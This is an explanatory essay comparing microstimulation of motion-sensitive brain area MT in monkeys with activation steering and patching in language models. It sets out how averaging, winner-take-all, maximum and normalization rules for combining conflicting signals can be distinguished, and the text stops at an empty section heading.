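# How to interpret activation steering outcomes when injected and natural signals conflict

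## How signals are injected into brains and language models

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers both inject activity into a working system and watch how its output changes. In an animal, the experimenter passes a weak current through a fine electrode (microstimulation) or shines light on neurons genetically engineered to respond to it (optogenetics). In a language model, the experimenter edits some of the numbers that the network computes between reading a text and producing the next word. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) draw this parallel in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. On their account, recordings show only that some activity accompanies a behaviour, and an intervention is needed to show that the activity helps cause it.

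An injected signal usually acts alongside a natural signal, which is the activity produced by whatever the monkey is seeing or the model is reading. The two can conflict. An experimenter might stimulate neurons that respond to upward motion while the screen shows downward motion, or push a model towards French while it reads English. The output may then fall between the two signals, follow one and not the other, or look just like the response to the stronger one alone. How much this outcome reveals about the way the system combines signals depends first on what the injection did to the natural signal, and that effect differs a lot between electrodes and the various edits to language models.

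### Motion neurons and the random-dot task

The primate work starts in the middle temporal area (MT, or V5), a region of visual cortex near the junction of the occipital, parietal and temporal lobes. Each MT neuron responds to a limited part of the visual field, its receptive field. More than 90% of MT neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion, according to *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990). Such a neuron's firing, plotted against direction, forms a bell-shaped curve (Jazayeri and Movshon, 2007, *Integration of sensory evidence in motion discrimination*). The curve peaks at the neuron's preferred direction, and researchers call the opposite direction the null direction.

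MT's layout makes it convenient for injection. Neighbouring neurons share a preferred direction of motion and form columns. The preferred direction shifts in an orderly way from one column to the next, so every point in the visual field has columns for a full set of directions. A current cannot target a single neuron, but because nearby neurons share a preference, activating a small ball of tissue still produces a fairly clean signal for one direction.

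In the standard task, a monkey fixes its gaze on a central point while dots flicker inside a circular window off to the side. The experimenter places this window over the receptive field of the neurons under study. Each dot appears briefly before another replaces it. Some replacements appear at a fixed offset, so those dots all seem to drift the same way, and the rest appear at random places. Coherence is the percentage of dots that share the motion (papers from around 1990 call it "correlation"). At 0% the motion is entirely random, and at 100% all the dots move together. After a second or two the dots vanish and two lights come on, one for the preferred direction and one for the null direction. The monkey reports the direction it saw by looking at one of the lights, and gets a drink if it is correct. Experimenters choose a range of coherences over which the monkey's accuracy goes from near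 chance to near perfect.

By 1990 there was good evidence that monkeys rely on MT for this task. Newsome and colleagues describe injections of a neurotoxin into MT that raised the coherence a monkey needed by a factor of three to eight, but only in the affected half of the visual field, and did not harm its ability to judge the orientation of a stationary pattern. They also recorded 60 single neurons during the task and estimated how well an observer could do it by comparing each neuron with an imaginary "antineuron" that prefers the opposite direction. For 76% of the neurons, the resulting threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's own. The signals were therefore good enough to support the behaviour, but it was still unknown whether changing the signals would change the behaviour.

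In the field's founding experiment, Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) delivered 10-microampere pulses, 200 per second, on a random half of trials, for exactly as long as the dots were on. Earlier measurements suggested that such a current directly activates neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode tip, so the experimenters chose sites where the neurons' preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres of electrode travel. The reward still depended only on the dots, as Cicmil and Krug point out in their review *Playing the electric light orchestra* (2015), so the monkey gained nothing by following the current.

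It followed the current anyway. Of 62 sites in three monkeys, 30 gave a statistically significant effect, and at 29 of those 30 the monkey chose the preferred direction of the stimulated neurons more often. The size of the effect has a natural unit. Let $c$ be the coherence, positive for preferred-direction motion and negative for null-direction motion, and let $s$ be 1 on stimulated trials and 0 otherwise. A logistic curve then describes the choices:

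$$P(\text{preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(c + b + \delta s)}}$$

Here $k$ is the monkey's sensitivity, $b$ is any standing bias, and $\delta$ is the amount of coherent motion that would have shifted the choices as much as the current did. In the two example experiments that Newsome and colleagues plot, $\delta$ was 7.7% and 20.1%. At the 20.1% site, null-direction motion of about 20% coherence would cancel the effect of the current, and an unbiased monkey would choose each light equally often.

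Several details make this bias hard to explain as a direct effect on eye movements. The direction of the required eye movement varied widely from site to site. In one electrode track, stimulation at two places 250 micrometres apart biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions, matching an abrupt reversal in the neurons' preferred direction between them. The effect shrank or disappeared when the dots were outside the stimulated neurons' receptive field. Cicmil and Krug report that raising the current to 80 microamperes eliminated the directional effect and worsened performance, presumably because the current reached columns of neurons that preferred other directions.

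Stimulation had no measurable effect at about half the sites. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* (DeAngelis and Newsome, 2004) offers a likely reason for many of these failures. DeAngelis and Newsome measured how strongly each of 102 sites was tuned to binocular disparity (the difference between the two eyes' images, a cue to depth), then stimulated it. In two of three monkeys, stimulating sites with weak disparity tuning strongly biased direction judgements, while stimulating sites with strong disparity tuning produced little or no bias, even though all the sites had strong direction tuning. The third monkey showed no such pattern. An injected signal can apparently be present and well formed but barely affect the choice, because the readout (the later stages that turn MT activity into a choice) gives that site little weight.

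### Activations, the residual stream and steering vectors

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, often of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + u_\ell(h_{\ell,1}, \dots, h_{\ell,t})$$

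The vector $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads and adds to. The update $u_\ell$ comes partly from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and partly from a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token.

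An injected signal stays in the residual stream unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. Attention also copies information between positions, so a fact that entered at one token may soon be present at several.

The simplest edit adds a vector. In the notation of Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, it is

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. Practice varies as to where the addition happens. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one layer and the final token, while Ye and colleagues add the vector only as the model generates its answer.

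The usual recipe for $v$ is a difference of means. The researcher collects texts that call for some behaviour, say answering with lots of emoji, and matched texts that do not, runs the model on both sets, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h(x_j^{-})$$

Subtraction removes most of what the two sets share (that the text is English, that it is a chat, that a question has just ended) and ideally leaves the part related to emoji.

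How well a vector steers a model can depend on which activations it was built from. Ye and colleagues kept the method of injection fixed in three models and changed only the texts and token positions from which they collected activations. Activations from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, before any answer exists, gave successful steering 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for activations averaged over the text of answers that already display the behaviour. They conclude that the useful signal reflects what the model is about to do more than what the text already contains. This matters for conflict experiments because, while a physiologist measures a site's preferred direction before stimulating it, researchers usually name a vector after the texts that produced it, and those may be a poor guide to what it carries.

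Steering strength also needs to be measured against a natural signal, just as a current in microamperes means little until it is converted into equivalent coherence. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) includes this comparison in its formula, $h' = h + \alpha \Delta d$, where $d$ is a direction that separates two languages and $\Delta$ is the average distance between them along it. At $\alpha = 1$, the edit is as large as a typical real change of language. The experiments go up to $\alpha = 30$, and if a steering vector overrides the prompt at thirty times the natural scale, the two signals were not equally strong. The same work uses random vectors of equal length as a control, since a large enough edit in any direction may disrupt a model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) also tests its vector after rescaling it to the size of the activation change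 between a correct and a shuffled version of the same input.

### Addition and replacement

The other basic edit discards the activation and puts in one from a different run:

$$h' = h^{\text{source}}$$

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference in this context. If the output doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else. Researchers often report the result as a patch score, where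 0 is the unpatched behaviour and 1 is the full behaviour of the source run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that scores can fall outside this range if a patch overshoots the source run's behaviour or moves the output in the opposite direction.

Replacing an activation $h$ with $h^{\text{source}}$ is the same as adding $h^{\text{source}} - h$. That vector depends on the current $h$ and cancels it exactly, whereas a steering vector is fixed in advance, so the result of steering still depends on $h$. Suppose a model's activation has a coordinate for language, with English negative and French positive. Adding 6 moves an English prompt at −4 to 2, on the French side, but moves a more strongly English prompt at −8 only to −2, still on the English side. Replacing the coordinate with 6 gives 6 for both prompts.

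Addition leaves the natural signal in place, so the two signals combine at the site of the edit. If they lie along the same direction, they merge into a single number. For example, −4 and 6 become 2, and the original values can't be recovered from the sum alone. The experimenter's addition produced that sum, so it isn't evidence of how the model resolves conflicts. Only what later layers do with it can be a finding about the model. If the signals lie along different directions, both remain readable, and the later layers have two signals to reconcile.

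Replacement removes the natural signal from the patched site, so any conflict must come from elsewhere. If a patch replaces the "Colosseum" activation with one for the Eiffel Tower at an early layer, later layers receive only the Eiffel Tower signal at that token. If the patch is applied much later, attention may already have copied the Colosseum information to the end of the prompt, where it survives the edit. Input that arrives after the patch can also reintroduce the old information. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes among the method's limits that the new value may not fit its context and that redundant circuits may keep producing the old behaviour. If a patched model still says "Rome", the two signals might have competed, or the model might never have used the patched copy.

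Replacement can also be partial. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes patches ranging from whole layers to single neurons, and argues that many of them amount to replacing a subspace (a chosen set of directions) and leaving the rest unchanged. A smaller patch leaves more of the natural signal in place.

Patching and steering also differ in which values they can insert. A patch from another run always inserts a value that the model computes for some input, though perhaps never alongside the current run's other activations. Adding a steering vector can produce values that the model doesn't compute for any input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the extreme case of an activation that has the same value for every possible input. Swapping that activation between runs could never change anything, yet adding a vector to it might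 steer the model well. Successful steering is therefore good evidence that the edit can control the model's behavior, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses that part of its activation to do so.

Microstimulation is closer to addition. The eyes keep driving MT while the current flows, and the monkey keeps using the visual signal. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, stimulated 63 sites in MT and a neighbouring motion area, and sometimes let the monkey decline the judgement for a smaller, certain reward. Stimulation changed both the monkey's choices and how often it declined, much as extra coherent motion would, with a little added noise. Sensitivity to the dots fell by only 17% on stimulated trials, whereas it should have disappeared if the current had replaced the visual signal.

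However, the match with $h + \alpha v$ is loose because current also recruits inhibition. In *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023) delivered single pulses to the motor cortex of three macaques. A pulse typically triggered spikes within about 12 milliseconds and then suppressed firing for up to 150 milliseconds, and each new pulse restarted the suppression. The chance that a pulse triggered a spike also depended on how active the neuron already was. We can only guess how much of this carries over to MT, because the pulses were delivered to a different part of the brain and at most 20 times per second. But at 200 pulses per second, the next pulse arrives after 5 milliseconds, long before such suppression would end. Some of the natural signal at the site may well disappear while the current is on. The intervention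 would then partly add to the natural signal and partly replace it, in proportions that experimenters don't directly set.

Even a perfectly clean injection would leave the outcome ambiguous. Suppose the current favours up, the dots move down, and the monkey picks each light half the time. The two signals might nearly cancel on every trial, leaving noise to decide, or the current might determine the choice on half the trials and the dots on the other half. Both would produce the same tally, and with only two lights the monkey cannot report a direction in between. A steered model that answers in French on half its runs is ambiguous in the same way, even though any number in the network can be edited. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) points out that a proposed mechanism can fit every measurement from patching one site at a time and still mispredict what happens when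 two sites change together. Averaging, winner-take-all and a maximum rule could each describe how the system handles conflicting signals, and the question is how well the form of the outcome can distinguish them.

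## What averaging, winner-take-all and maximum rules predict

A monkey that can look anywhere on a ring, rather than at one of two lights, reports an angle. A combination rule is the function that maps the natural and injected signals to that angle, or to another output such as a firing rate or the probability of a word. Suppose the natural signal points to 0° with strength 2 and the injected signal points to 90° with strength 1, in the same units.

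### Summation and averaging

Let $u(\theta)$ be an arrow of length 1 in direction $\theta$, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two strengths. Vector summation scales each arrow by its strength and adds them:

$$V_{\text{sum}} = s_1 u(\theta_1) + s_2 u(\theta_2)$$

The result has a component of 2 along 0° and a component of 1 along 90°. Its length is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and its direction is $\arctan(1/2) \approx 26.6°$. Vector averaging divides the same sum by the total strength:

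$$V_{\text{avg}} = \frac{s_1 u(\theta_1) + s_2 u(\theta_2)}{s_1 + s_2}$$

The length drops to 0.75 but the direction is still 26.6°, so someone who records only directions can't tell the two rules apart. If the output also has a size, such as the acceleration of the eye, doubling both strengths will separate them, because the sum doubles and the average doesn't change. (Averaging the two angles as ordinary numbers would give 30°, a difference that few experiments could detect.)

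Both rules extend to a whole population of neurons. *Microstimulation in a spiking neural network model of the midbrain superior colliculus* describes both for the superior colliculus, an area that helps direct fast eye movements. Under averaging, the output is $\sum F_n M_n / \sum F_n$, where $M_n$ is the movement that neuron $n$ encodes and $F_n$ is its firing rate. Under summation, each spike adds a small, fixed movement vector. Researchers still disagree about which rule the colliculus uses.

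For slower tracking movements there is good evidence of averaging, at least between two natural signals. Lisberger and Ferrera (1997), in *Vector Averaging for Smooth Pursuit Eye Movements Initiated by Two Moving Targets*, showed three monkeys two identical spots moving in different directions. After 150 milliseconds one spot vanished and the monkey had to follow the other. The eye began to accelerate before the monkey could know which spot would remain. Lisberger and Ferrera expressed this early acceleration as $w_T T + w_D D$, where $T$ and $D$ are the average accelerations for each spot on its own. Equal averaging predicts that the two weights add up to 1, and summation predicts 2. In seven experiments the mean total ranged from 0.67 to 1.17. (Their equal average divides by the number of signals and not by the total strength. For strengths of 2 and 1 that gives a length of 1.12, again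 at 26.6°.)

### Winner-take-all and the maximum rule

Under winner-take-all, the output on each trial follows one signal and ignores the other. If $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise in the strength of signal $i$, the rule is

$$\theta_{\text{out}} = \theta_k, \qquad k = \arg\max_i \,(s_i + \varepsilon_i)$$

Without noise, the natural signal wins every time and the injection has no effect. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.64 on each strength, the natural signal wins on two thirds of trials. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 raises that to 92%.

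The maximum rule is about the size of a response:

$$R_{12} = \max(R_1, R_2)$$

Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the responses to each signal alone, and $R_{12}$ the response to both. If $R_1 = 2$ and $R_2 = 1$, the maximum rule predicts $R_{12} = 2$, plain addition predicts 3, and equal averaging predicts 1.5. Both the maximum rule and averaging predict a response below the sum, so observing one is weak evidence for either rule. *A Normalization Circuit Underlying Coding of Spatial Attention* reports responses below the sum in 232 of 236 prefrontal units when several stimuli appeared together, but the evidence for averaging came from the size of the responses.

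Winner-take-all and the maximum rule can each hold without the other. If noise lets the injected signal win, the output may have that signal's strength of 1, which violates the maximum rule because the natural signal has strength 2. A system could also respond with strength 2 at 26.6°, which satisfies the maximum rule but not winner-take-all, because that direction matches neither signal.

The literature often uses one name for both winner-take-all and maximum rules. Cicmil and Krug review an experiment in which monkeys detected stimulation at two sites in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. When the sites were far apart, performance followed the better site, which Cicmil and Krug interpret as "winner-takes-all" competition. But the monkeys were reporting activation at either site, not choosing between the sites. The result therefore supports a maximum rule and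 leaves open whether one signal suppressed the other.

Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, recorded from single cells in a patch of cortex that responds mainly to faces. They showed 1,000 pairs of faces side by side and compared each cell's tuning to a face in a pair with its tuning to the same face alone. For faces on the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, the tuning hardly changed (a slope of 0.96, where 1 means no change). For faces on the same side it disappeared (a slope of −0.03), even though the cells responded to those faces when they appeared alone. The face on the opposite side won because of its position, whether or not the cell preferred it. A cell that preferred the losing face should therefore have responded less to the pair than to that face alone, contrary to the maximum rule. With one face above the other,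 the slopes were 0.45 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 that averaging predicts.

### Why a mean over trials hides the rule

Suppose winner-take-all sends two thirds of the reports to 0° and one third to 90°. The mean of these reports, as arrows of length 1, is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,u(0°) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,u(90°)$$

This is the same arrow that vector averaging produced, with a length of 0.75 and a direction of 26.6°. The circular mean is the direction of the mean arrow, so it is the same under both rules. But the monkey never reported 26.6° under winner-take-all, while under averaging it reported a direction close to 26.6° on every trial.

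Reporting the spread as well as the mean doesn't fully solve the problem, so one also has to look at the shape of the distribution. The length of the mean arrow measures how tightly the reports cluster, and averaging with little noise would give a length near 1. But a single broad hump centred on 26.6°, with a standard deviation of about 44°, would also give a length of 0.75.

Lisberger and Ferrera checked this. If the monkeys had tracked one spot on some trials and the other spot on the rest, the difference $w_T - w_D$ would have clustered near +1 and −1. In all seven experiments it formed a single peak near zero, and on very few trials did the monkeys appear to track one spot alone. This rules out trial-by-trial alternation as the source of their averages, but only for the start of a tracking movement. They also mention unpublished observations that tracking comes much closer to winner-take-all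 just after a fast eye movement to one of the spots, so averaging isn't a fixed property of the tracking system.

The response measured on a single trial can itself be an average over time. *Single neurons may encode simultaneous stimuli by switching between activity patterns* tests for neurons whose overall response to two sounds looks like an average but which carry information about each sound at different moments. The analysis compares the activity on each two-sound trial, in 50-millisecond steps, with the activity that each sound evokes alone. *Multiple objects evoke fluctuating responses in several regions of the visual pathway* uses a statistical test that compares a mixture of two single-stimulus responses with alternatives such as one intermediate response. The paper reports that this test tends to classify a neuron that switches partway through a presentation as intermediate, and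 is likely to classify one that follows the same stimulus on 90% of trials as responding to that stimulus alone. Similar problems would affect behavioural reports. With noise of 0.5 in the example above, the injected signal wins on only 8% of trials, so an experimenter could easily conclude that the injection had failed.

### How a discrete answer disguises addition

Language models usually give discrete outputs. Suppose a prompt leaves a model choosing between answers A and B, and let $L$ be the natural log-odds of A, meaning the natural logarithm of $P(A)/P(B)$ before any edit. If steering adds a shift $\Delta$, then

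$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(L + \Delta)}}$$

With $L = 2$ and no edit, $P(A)$ is 0.88. A shift of −3 lowers the log-odds to −1 and $P(A)$ to 0.27. $P(A)$ falls smoothly between these values, but the top answer switches from A to B at a shift of −2, with $P(A)$ at 0.52 for a shift of −1.9 and 0.48 for −2.1. An experimenter who records only the top answer will see the prompt win before the switch and the edit win after it. That looks like winner-take-all, although the model adds the shift to the prompt's log-odds in every case.

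Sampling can also make a combination of the two signals look like winner-take-all. If the model samples its answer from these probabilities, the shift of −3 produces A on 27% of runs and B on 73%. The log-odds are −1 on every run, and the answers vary only because of the final draw, so this split doesn't show that the prompt determined the answer on some runs and the edit on the others. The same caution applies to the two-light task, whose logistic curve has the same form.

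Changing the strength of the natural signal can distinguish addition from a real takeover. Suppose the edit takes over completely on about 70% of runs, always producing B, and has no effect on the rest. At $L = 2$, $P(A)$ is then about 0.27, the same as under addition. If a stronger prompt raises $L$ to 6, addition leaves log-odds of 3, so $P(A)$ rises to 0.95. Under the takeover, $P(A)$ can't exceed about 0.30, however strong the prompt. Real models may not follow either curve exactly, partly because later layers can change the size of the shift, for example through layer normalization, which rescales activations.

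### Independent detection

Some experiments ask only whether the subject noticed anything. Two signals can then improve performance without combining at all. If one detector catches its signal with probability $p$, and a second detector independently catches the other signal with probability $q$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)(1-q)$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$, this is 0.72. That is higher than the probability for either signal alone, so the maximum rule seems to fail, but lower than the 0.9 that adding the probabilities would give. The result looks like weak summation, even though no stage of the system has added the two signals.

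*Seeing and Hearing a Word* (Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli, 2013) measures summation with an index $k$ that runs from 0 (no benefit) to 1 (full pooling of signal energy). When $n$ equally detectable components appear together, each needs $n^{-k}$ times the energy it would need alone. The paper puts $k$ for independent detection at about 0.57 for vision and 0.80 for hearing. The values differ because detection improves more steeply with signal strength in one sense than in the other. At 0.57, two visual components shown together each need about a third less energy. Two separate detectors are enough to produce this reduction, so it doesn't require a shared one.

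The visual figure follows from a common model of detection. Let the probability of missing a pattern of contrast $c$ be $e^{-c^{\beta}}$, with contrast in suitable units. Independent misses multiply, so the exponents add, and two patterns are as detectable as one pattern of contrast

$$c_{12} = \left(c_1^{\beta} + c_2^{\beta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is Minkowski summation, which is ordinary addition at $\beta = 1$ and approaches the maximum rule as $\beta$ grows. Energy is proportional to the square of contrast, so $k = 2/\beta$, and a $\beta$ of 3.5 gives 0.57. According to *Summation of perceptual cues in natural visual scenes*, early studies of striped patterns found exponents between 3 and 4 and took them as a sign of independent detection. The arithmetic worked well, but few researchers formally showed that the detections were independent, and some have argued that interactions between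 similarly tuned channels explain the incomplete summation.

Minkowski summation is also hard to distinguish from the maximum rule when the signals differ in strength. With $\beta = 4$, strengths of 2 and 1 combine to 2.03, which almost no experiment could distinguish from the 2 that the maximum rule predicts. Two strengths of 1 combine to 1.19, whereas the maximum rule predicts 1. A test of the maximum rule should therefore use signals that are equally detectable alone.

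Kim, Callier and colleagues (2015), in *Sensitivity to microstimulation of somatosensory cortex distributed over multiple electrodes*, applied the independent-detection formula to currents in the touch area of two monkeys' brains. In the main experiments, thresholds fell as the number of electrodes rose from one to four, by about as much as independence predicts. But the improvement over the most sensitive single electrode was less than 10%. Whether four electrodes seem to summate or to follow a maximum rule therefore depends partly on whether they are compared with the average electrode or the best one. The formula can also mislead if it isn't corrected for guessing. In a two-choice task, two useless signals each give 50% correct, and the uncorrected formula predicts 75% for the two together.

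### Divisive normalization

A single equation can produce results that look like averaging under some conditions and like winner-take-all or a maximum under others. In divisive normalization, the pooled activity of a group of neurons divides each neuron's input. A simple version for two signals gives each the weight

$$w_i = \frac{s_i^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + s_1^{\,n} + s_2^{\,n}}$$

and the output is $w_1 u(\theta_1) + w_2 u(\theta_2)$. The exponent $n$ exaggerates differences in strength. The constant $\sigma$ matters mainly when both signals are weak, so take it as zero for the moment. With $n = 1$, strengths of 2 and 1 get weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which is vector averaging. With $n = 2$, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the output points to 14°. With $n = 4$ it points to 3.6°, and ordinary noise in the reports would make that look like a win for the natural signal. Equal strengths give 45° whatever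 the exponent.

Busse, Wade and Carandini (2009), in *Representation of Concurrent Stimuli by Population Activity in Visual Cortex*, found this kind of transition in V1 of anaesthetised cats. They showed the cats two overlapping striped patterns (gratings) with different orientations, varied the contrast of each, and described the population's response as a weighted sum of its responses to each grating alone. In one experiment, when both gratings were at 12% contrast, each had a weight of 0.77. When one was at 50% and the other at 12%, the weights were 0.92 and 0.02, even though the weaker grating evoked a large response when shown alone. Their normalization equation fitted the full range of contrasts with five parameters. Choosing separate weights for every combination of contrasts took 21 parameters and fitted only slightly better.

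"Averaging" is only approximate, since the weights for equal contrasts averaged 0.67 across nine experiments, not 0.5. In the fitted equation, the weight for two equal, high-contrast gratings approaches $2^{-n/2}$, which is 0.59 at the median fitted exponent of $n = 1.5$ and would be 0.5, an exact average, at $n = 2$.

In Busse and colleagues' data, when the two orientations had similar contrasts, the population's response had a peak at each orientation rather than a single peak between them. The final report would therefore depend on how a later stage reads this activity. Taking a vector average would produce an intermediate orientation, while picking the highest peak would produce one of the two originals.

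People seem to have some choice over the readout. In *Integration across directions in dynamic random dot displays*, Zohary, Scase and Braddick asked people to judge the overall direction of dots moving in a lopsided range of directions. When the directional signals were similarly strong, people tended to perceive the mean direction, and as one became more prominent, most people's judgements moved towards it. Some could report either the mean or the most common direction, depending on the instructions, so a shift from averaging to winner-take-all needn't mean that the sensory signals are combining differently.

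For a single neuron, normalization can also imitate the maximum rule. Bao and Tsao use the form

$$R = \frac{A w_1 c_1 + B w_2 c_2}{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \sigma}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the cell's responses to each object alone at high contrast, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the contrasts, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ reflect how strongly neighbouring cells respond to each object. Take $A = 10$ and $B = 2$, with $\sigma$ negligible. If the products $w_1 c_1$ and $w_2 c_2$ are equal, the response is 6, the average. If the first is ten times the second, the response is 9.3, close to the maximum. But if the second is ten times the first, the response is 2.7, close to the *smaller* of the two. Normalization favours the input that dominates the pool, and this looks like a maximum rule only when the cell prefers the same input.

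A good fit to the normalization equation doesn't identify the circuit either. *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex* reproduces both of Busse and colleagues' regimes with a model that lacks the surround normalization Busse and colleagues proposed. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* treats normalization as a computation that various mechanisms could carry out. *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model* (Song, Ruff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strength of normalization also varies widely between neurons in higher visual areas. Two stimulated sites might therefore give different outcomes even if both normalize their inputs.

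### Measurements that separate the rules

The most useful single measurement is a continuous report on every trial, taken at several strengths of the injected signal. In the table, the natural signal stays at 0° with strength 2, while the injected signal stays at 90° and varies in strength. The winner-take-all predictions assume that each signal's probability of winning is proportional to its strength.

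| Injected strength | Averaging: reports cluster at | Winner-take-all: share of reports at 90° | Mean direction under both rules | Normalization with $n = 4$: reports cluster at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14° | 20% | 14° | 0.2° |
| 1 | 26.6° | 33% | 26.6° | 3.6° |
| 2 | 45° | 50% | 45° | 45° |
| 4 | 63.4° | 67% | 63.4° | 86.4° |

Averaging predicts one cluster that moves from 0° towards 90°, while winner-take-all predicts two fixed clusters, with trials shifting from one to the other. Steep normalization resembles winner-take-all at most strengths but produces a cluster at 45° when the signals are equal, so an experiment that tests only very unequal signals would miss this difference.

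Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2025), in *Linking neural population formatting to function*, varied relative strength in this way. They stimulated either MT or the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), a frontal area linked to decisions and expected reward, while monkeys reported motion on a ring. Lowering the coherence of the dots moved the reports closer to the stimulated direction with MT stimulation, but with dlPFC stimulation it led the monkeys to report the stimulated direction on more trials. A stronger injection in one area could not easily explain this difference, so it is much better evidence for two different outcomes than a comparison at one strength would be.

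For a language model, the log-odds of the possible answers can replace the continuous report. The experimenter can read them directly on each run, before sampling adds randomness, and can vary both the prompt's evidence and the size of the edit. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* explains that the wedge index $R$ is 1 for pure winner-take-all and 2 for pure averaging. A summary like this is convenient for angles, but it can't replace the full distribution.

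The angle between the signals affects how easily averaging can be distinguished from winner-take-all. If a natural signal of strength 2 points to 0° and an injected signal of strength 1 points to 180°, the vector average points to 0°, as winner-take-all also predicts. If noise occasionally makes the injected signal stronger, the average flips to 180° on those trials, so averaging also produces two clusters. Lisberger and Ferrera left opposite directions out of their single-trial analysis because many pairs of weights fit the same movement. At small separations, winner-take-all can look like averaging. For example, if reports scatter with a standard deviation of 15°, two equal clusters 30° apart merge into a single hump. Separations near 90° avoid both problems, unless the reports are very noisy.

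## Monkeys judging motion while area MT is stimulated

With only two lights to choose from, a monkey can't report a direction between the one the dots move in and the one the stimulation favors. Salzman and Newsome (1994) offered eight lights, 45° apart, one for each direction in which the dots might move. On some trials they stimulated an MT site while the dots moved, and the site's preferred direction could differ from the dots' direction by up to 180°. The monkeys usually chose the light for one of these two directions and rarely chose a light in between. Salzman and Newsome inferred that later stages of the brain decode MT activity by winner-take-all.

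How strongly this result counts against averaging depends on how far apart the signals were. At 45° there is no light between them, so even a monkey that averaged perfectly would have to choose one signal or the other. At 90° there is one light between them, but the average is closest to it only if the two signals are fairly similar in strength. If the dots signal 0° and the current signals 90°, the average falls below 22.5°, closest to the 0° light, when the dots' signal is more than about 2.4 times as strong as the current's. The same ratio applies at 135°. The experiment is therefore good evidence against averaging when the signals are similar in strength and at least 90° apart, but much weaker evidence in other cases.

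### Eye velocity as the response

When a monkey tracks a moving target, its response is graded rather than a choice between lights. Groh, Born and Newsome (1996), in *A comparison of the effects of microstimulation in area MT on saccades*, had two monkeys track a target that appeared in the receptive field of an MT site. The target then moved in the site's preferred or null direction, or stayed still. They stimulated the site with a current of 20 to 80 microamperes from the target's appearance until the monkey's eyes jumped to it.

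This jump, called a saccade, reflects the monkey's estimate of the target's velocity, because the eyes have to land ahead of a moving target. For example, if a saccade takes 200 milliseconds to prepare and lands 2° ahead, the estimated speed is 10° per second. Smooth pursuit, the slower movement that keeps the eyes on the target, also reflects an estimate of velocity. Groh and colleagues measured it over the first 60 milliseconds after the saccade.

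Suppose the current produces a signal for motion at 10° per second in the preferred direction, and give the two signals equal weight. With preferred-direction motion as positive, the rules predict these eye velocities, in degrees per second:

| Target velocity | Summation | Averaging | The current always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +30 | +15 | +10 |
| 0 | +10 | +5 | +10 |
| −20 | −10 | −5 | +10 |

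Summing the injected and natural signals would shift every velocity by the same amount. Averaging them would pull every velocity towards 10, so the current should slow pursuit of a target that already moves quickly in the preferred direction.

In their full 1997 account, Groh, Born and Newsome classified 55 of 122 experiments as vector averaging for pursuit and 70 for saccades. Summation fitted only 6 for pursuit and 2 for saccades. Stimulation seemed to impair motion processing in 47 experiments for pursuit and 41 for saccades, and it had no effect in the other 14 and 9. Averaging fitted far more experiments than summation when stimulation seemed to add a velocity signal, but for pursuit this happened in only half of the experiments.

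The distinction between averaging and impairment is also not sharp. If the current introduced a signal for zero velocity, equal averaging would turn velocities of 20, 0 and −20 into 10, 0 and −10, which would look like a general weakening of motion signals. The spread of the current could also have caused impairment, since some currents reached 80 microamperes, the level that eliminated the directional effect in the two-light task.

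The same current often affected saccades and pursuit differently. In the 1996 summary, stimulation altered pursuit in 71 of 123 experiments, saccades in 78, and both in 50. If the two effects were unrelated, both would be expected in about 45 experiments, so an effect on one movement only weakly predicted an effect on the other. Groh and colleagues concluded that the pathways from MT to the two eye-movement systems overlap only partly. The brain may therefore not use a single rule to read MT.

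### Reporting any direction on a ring

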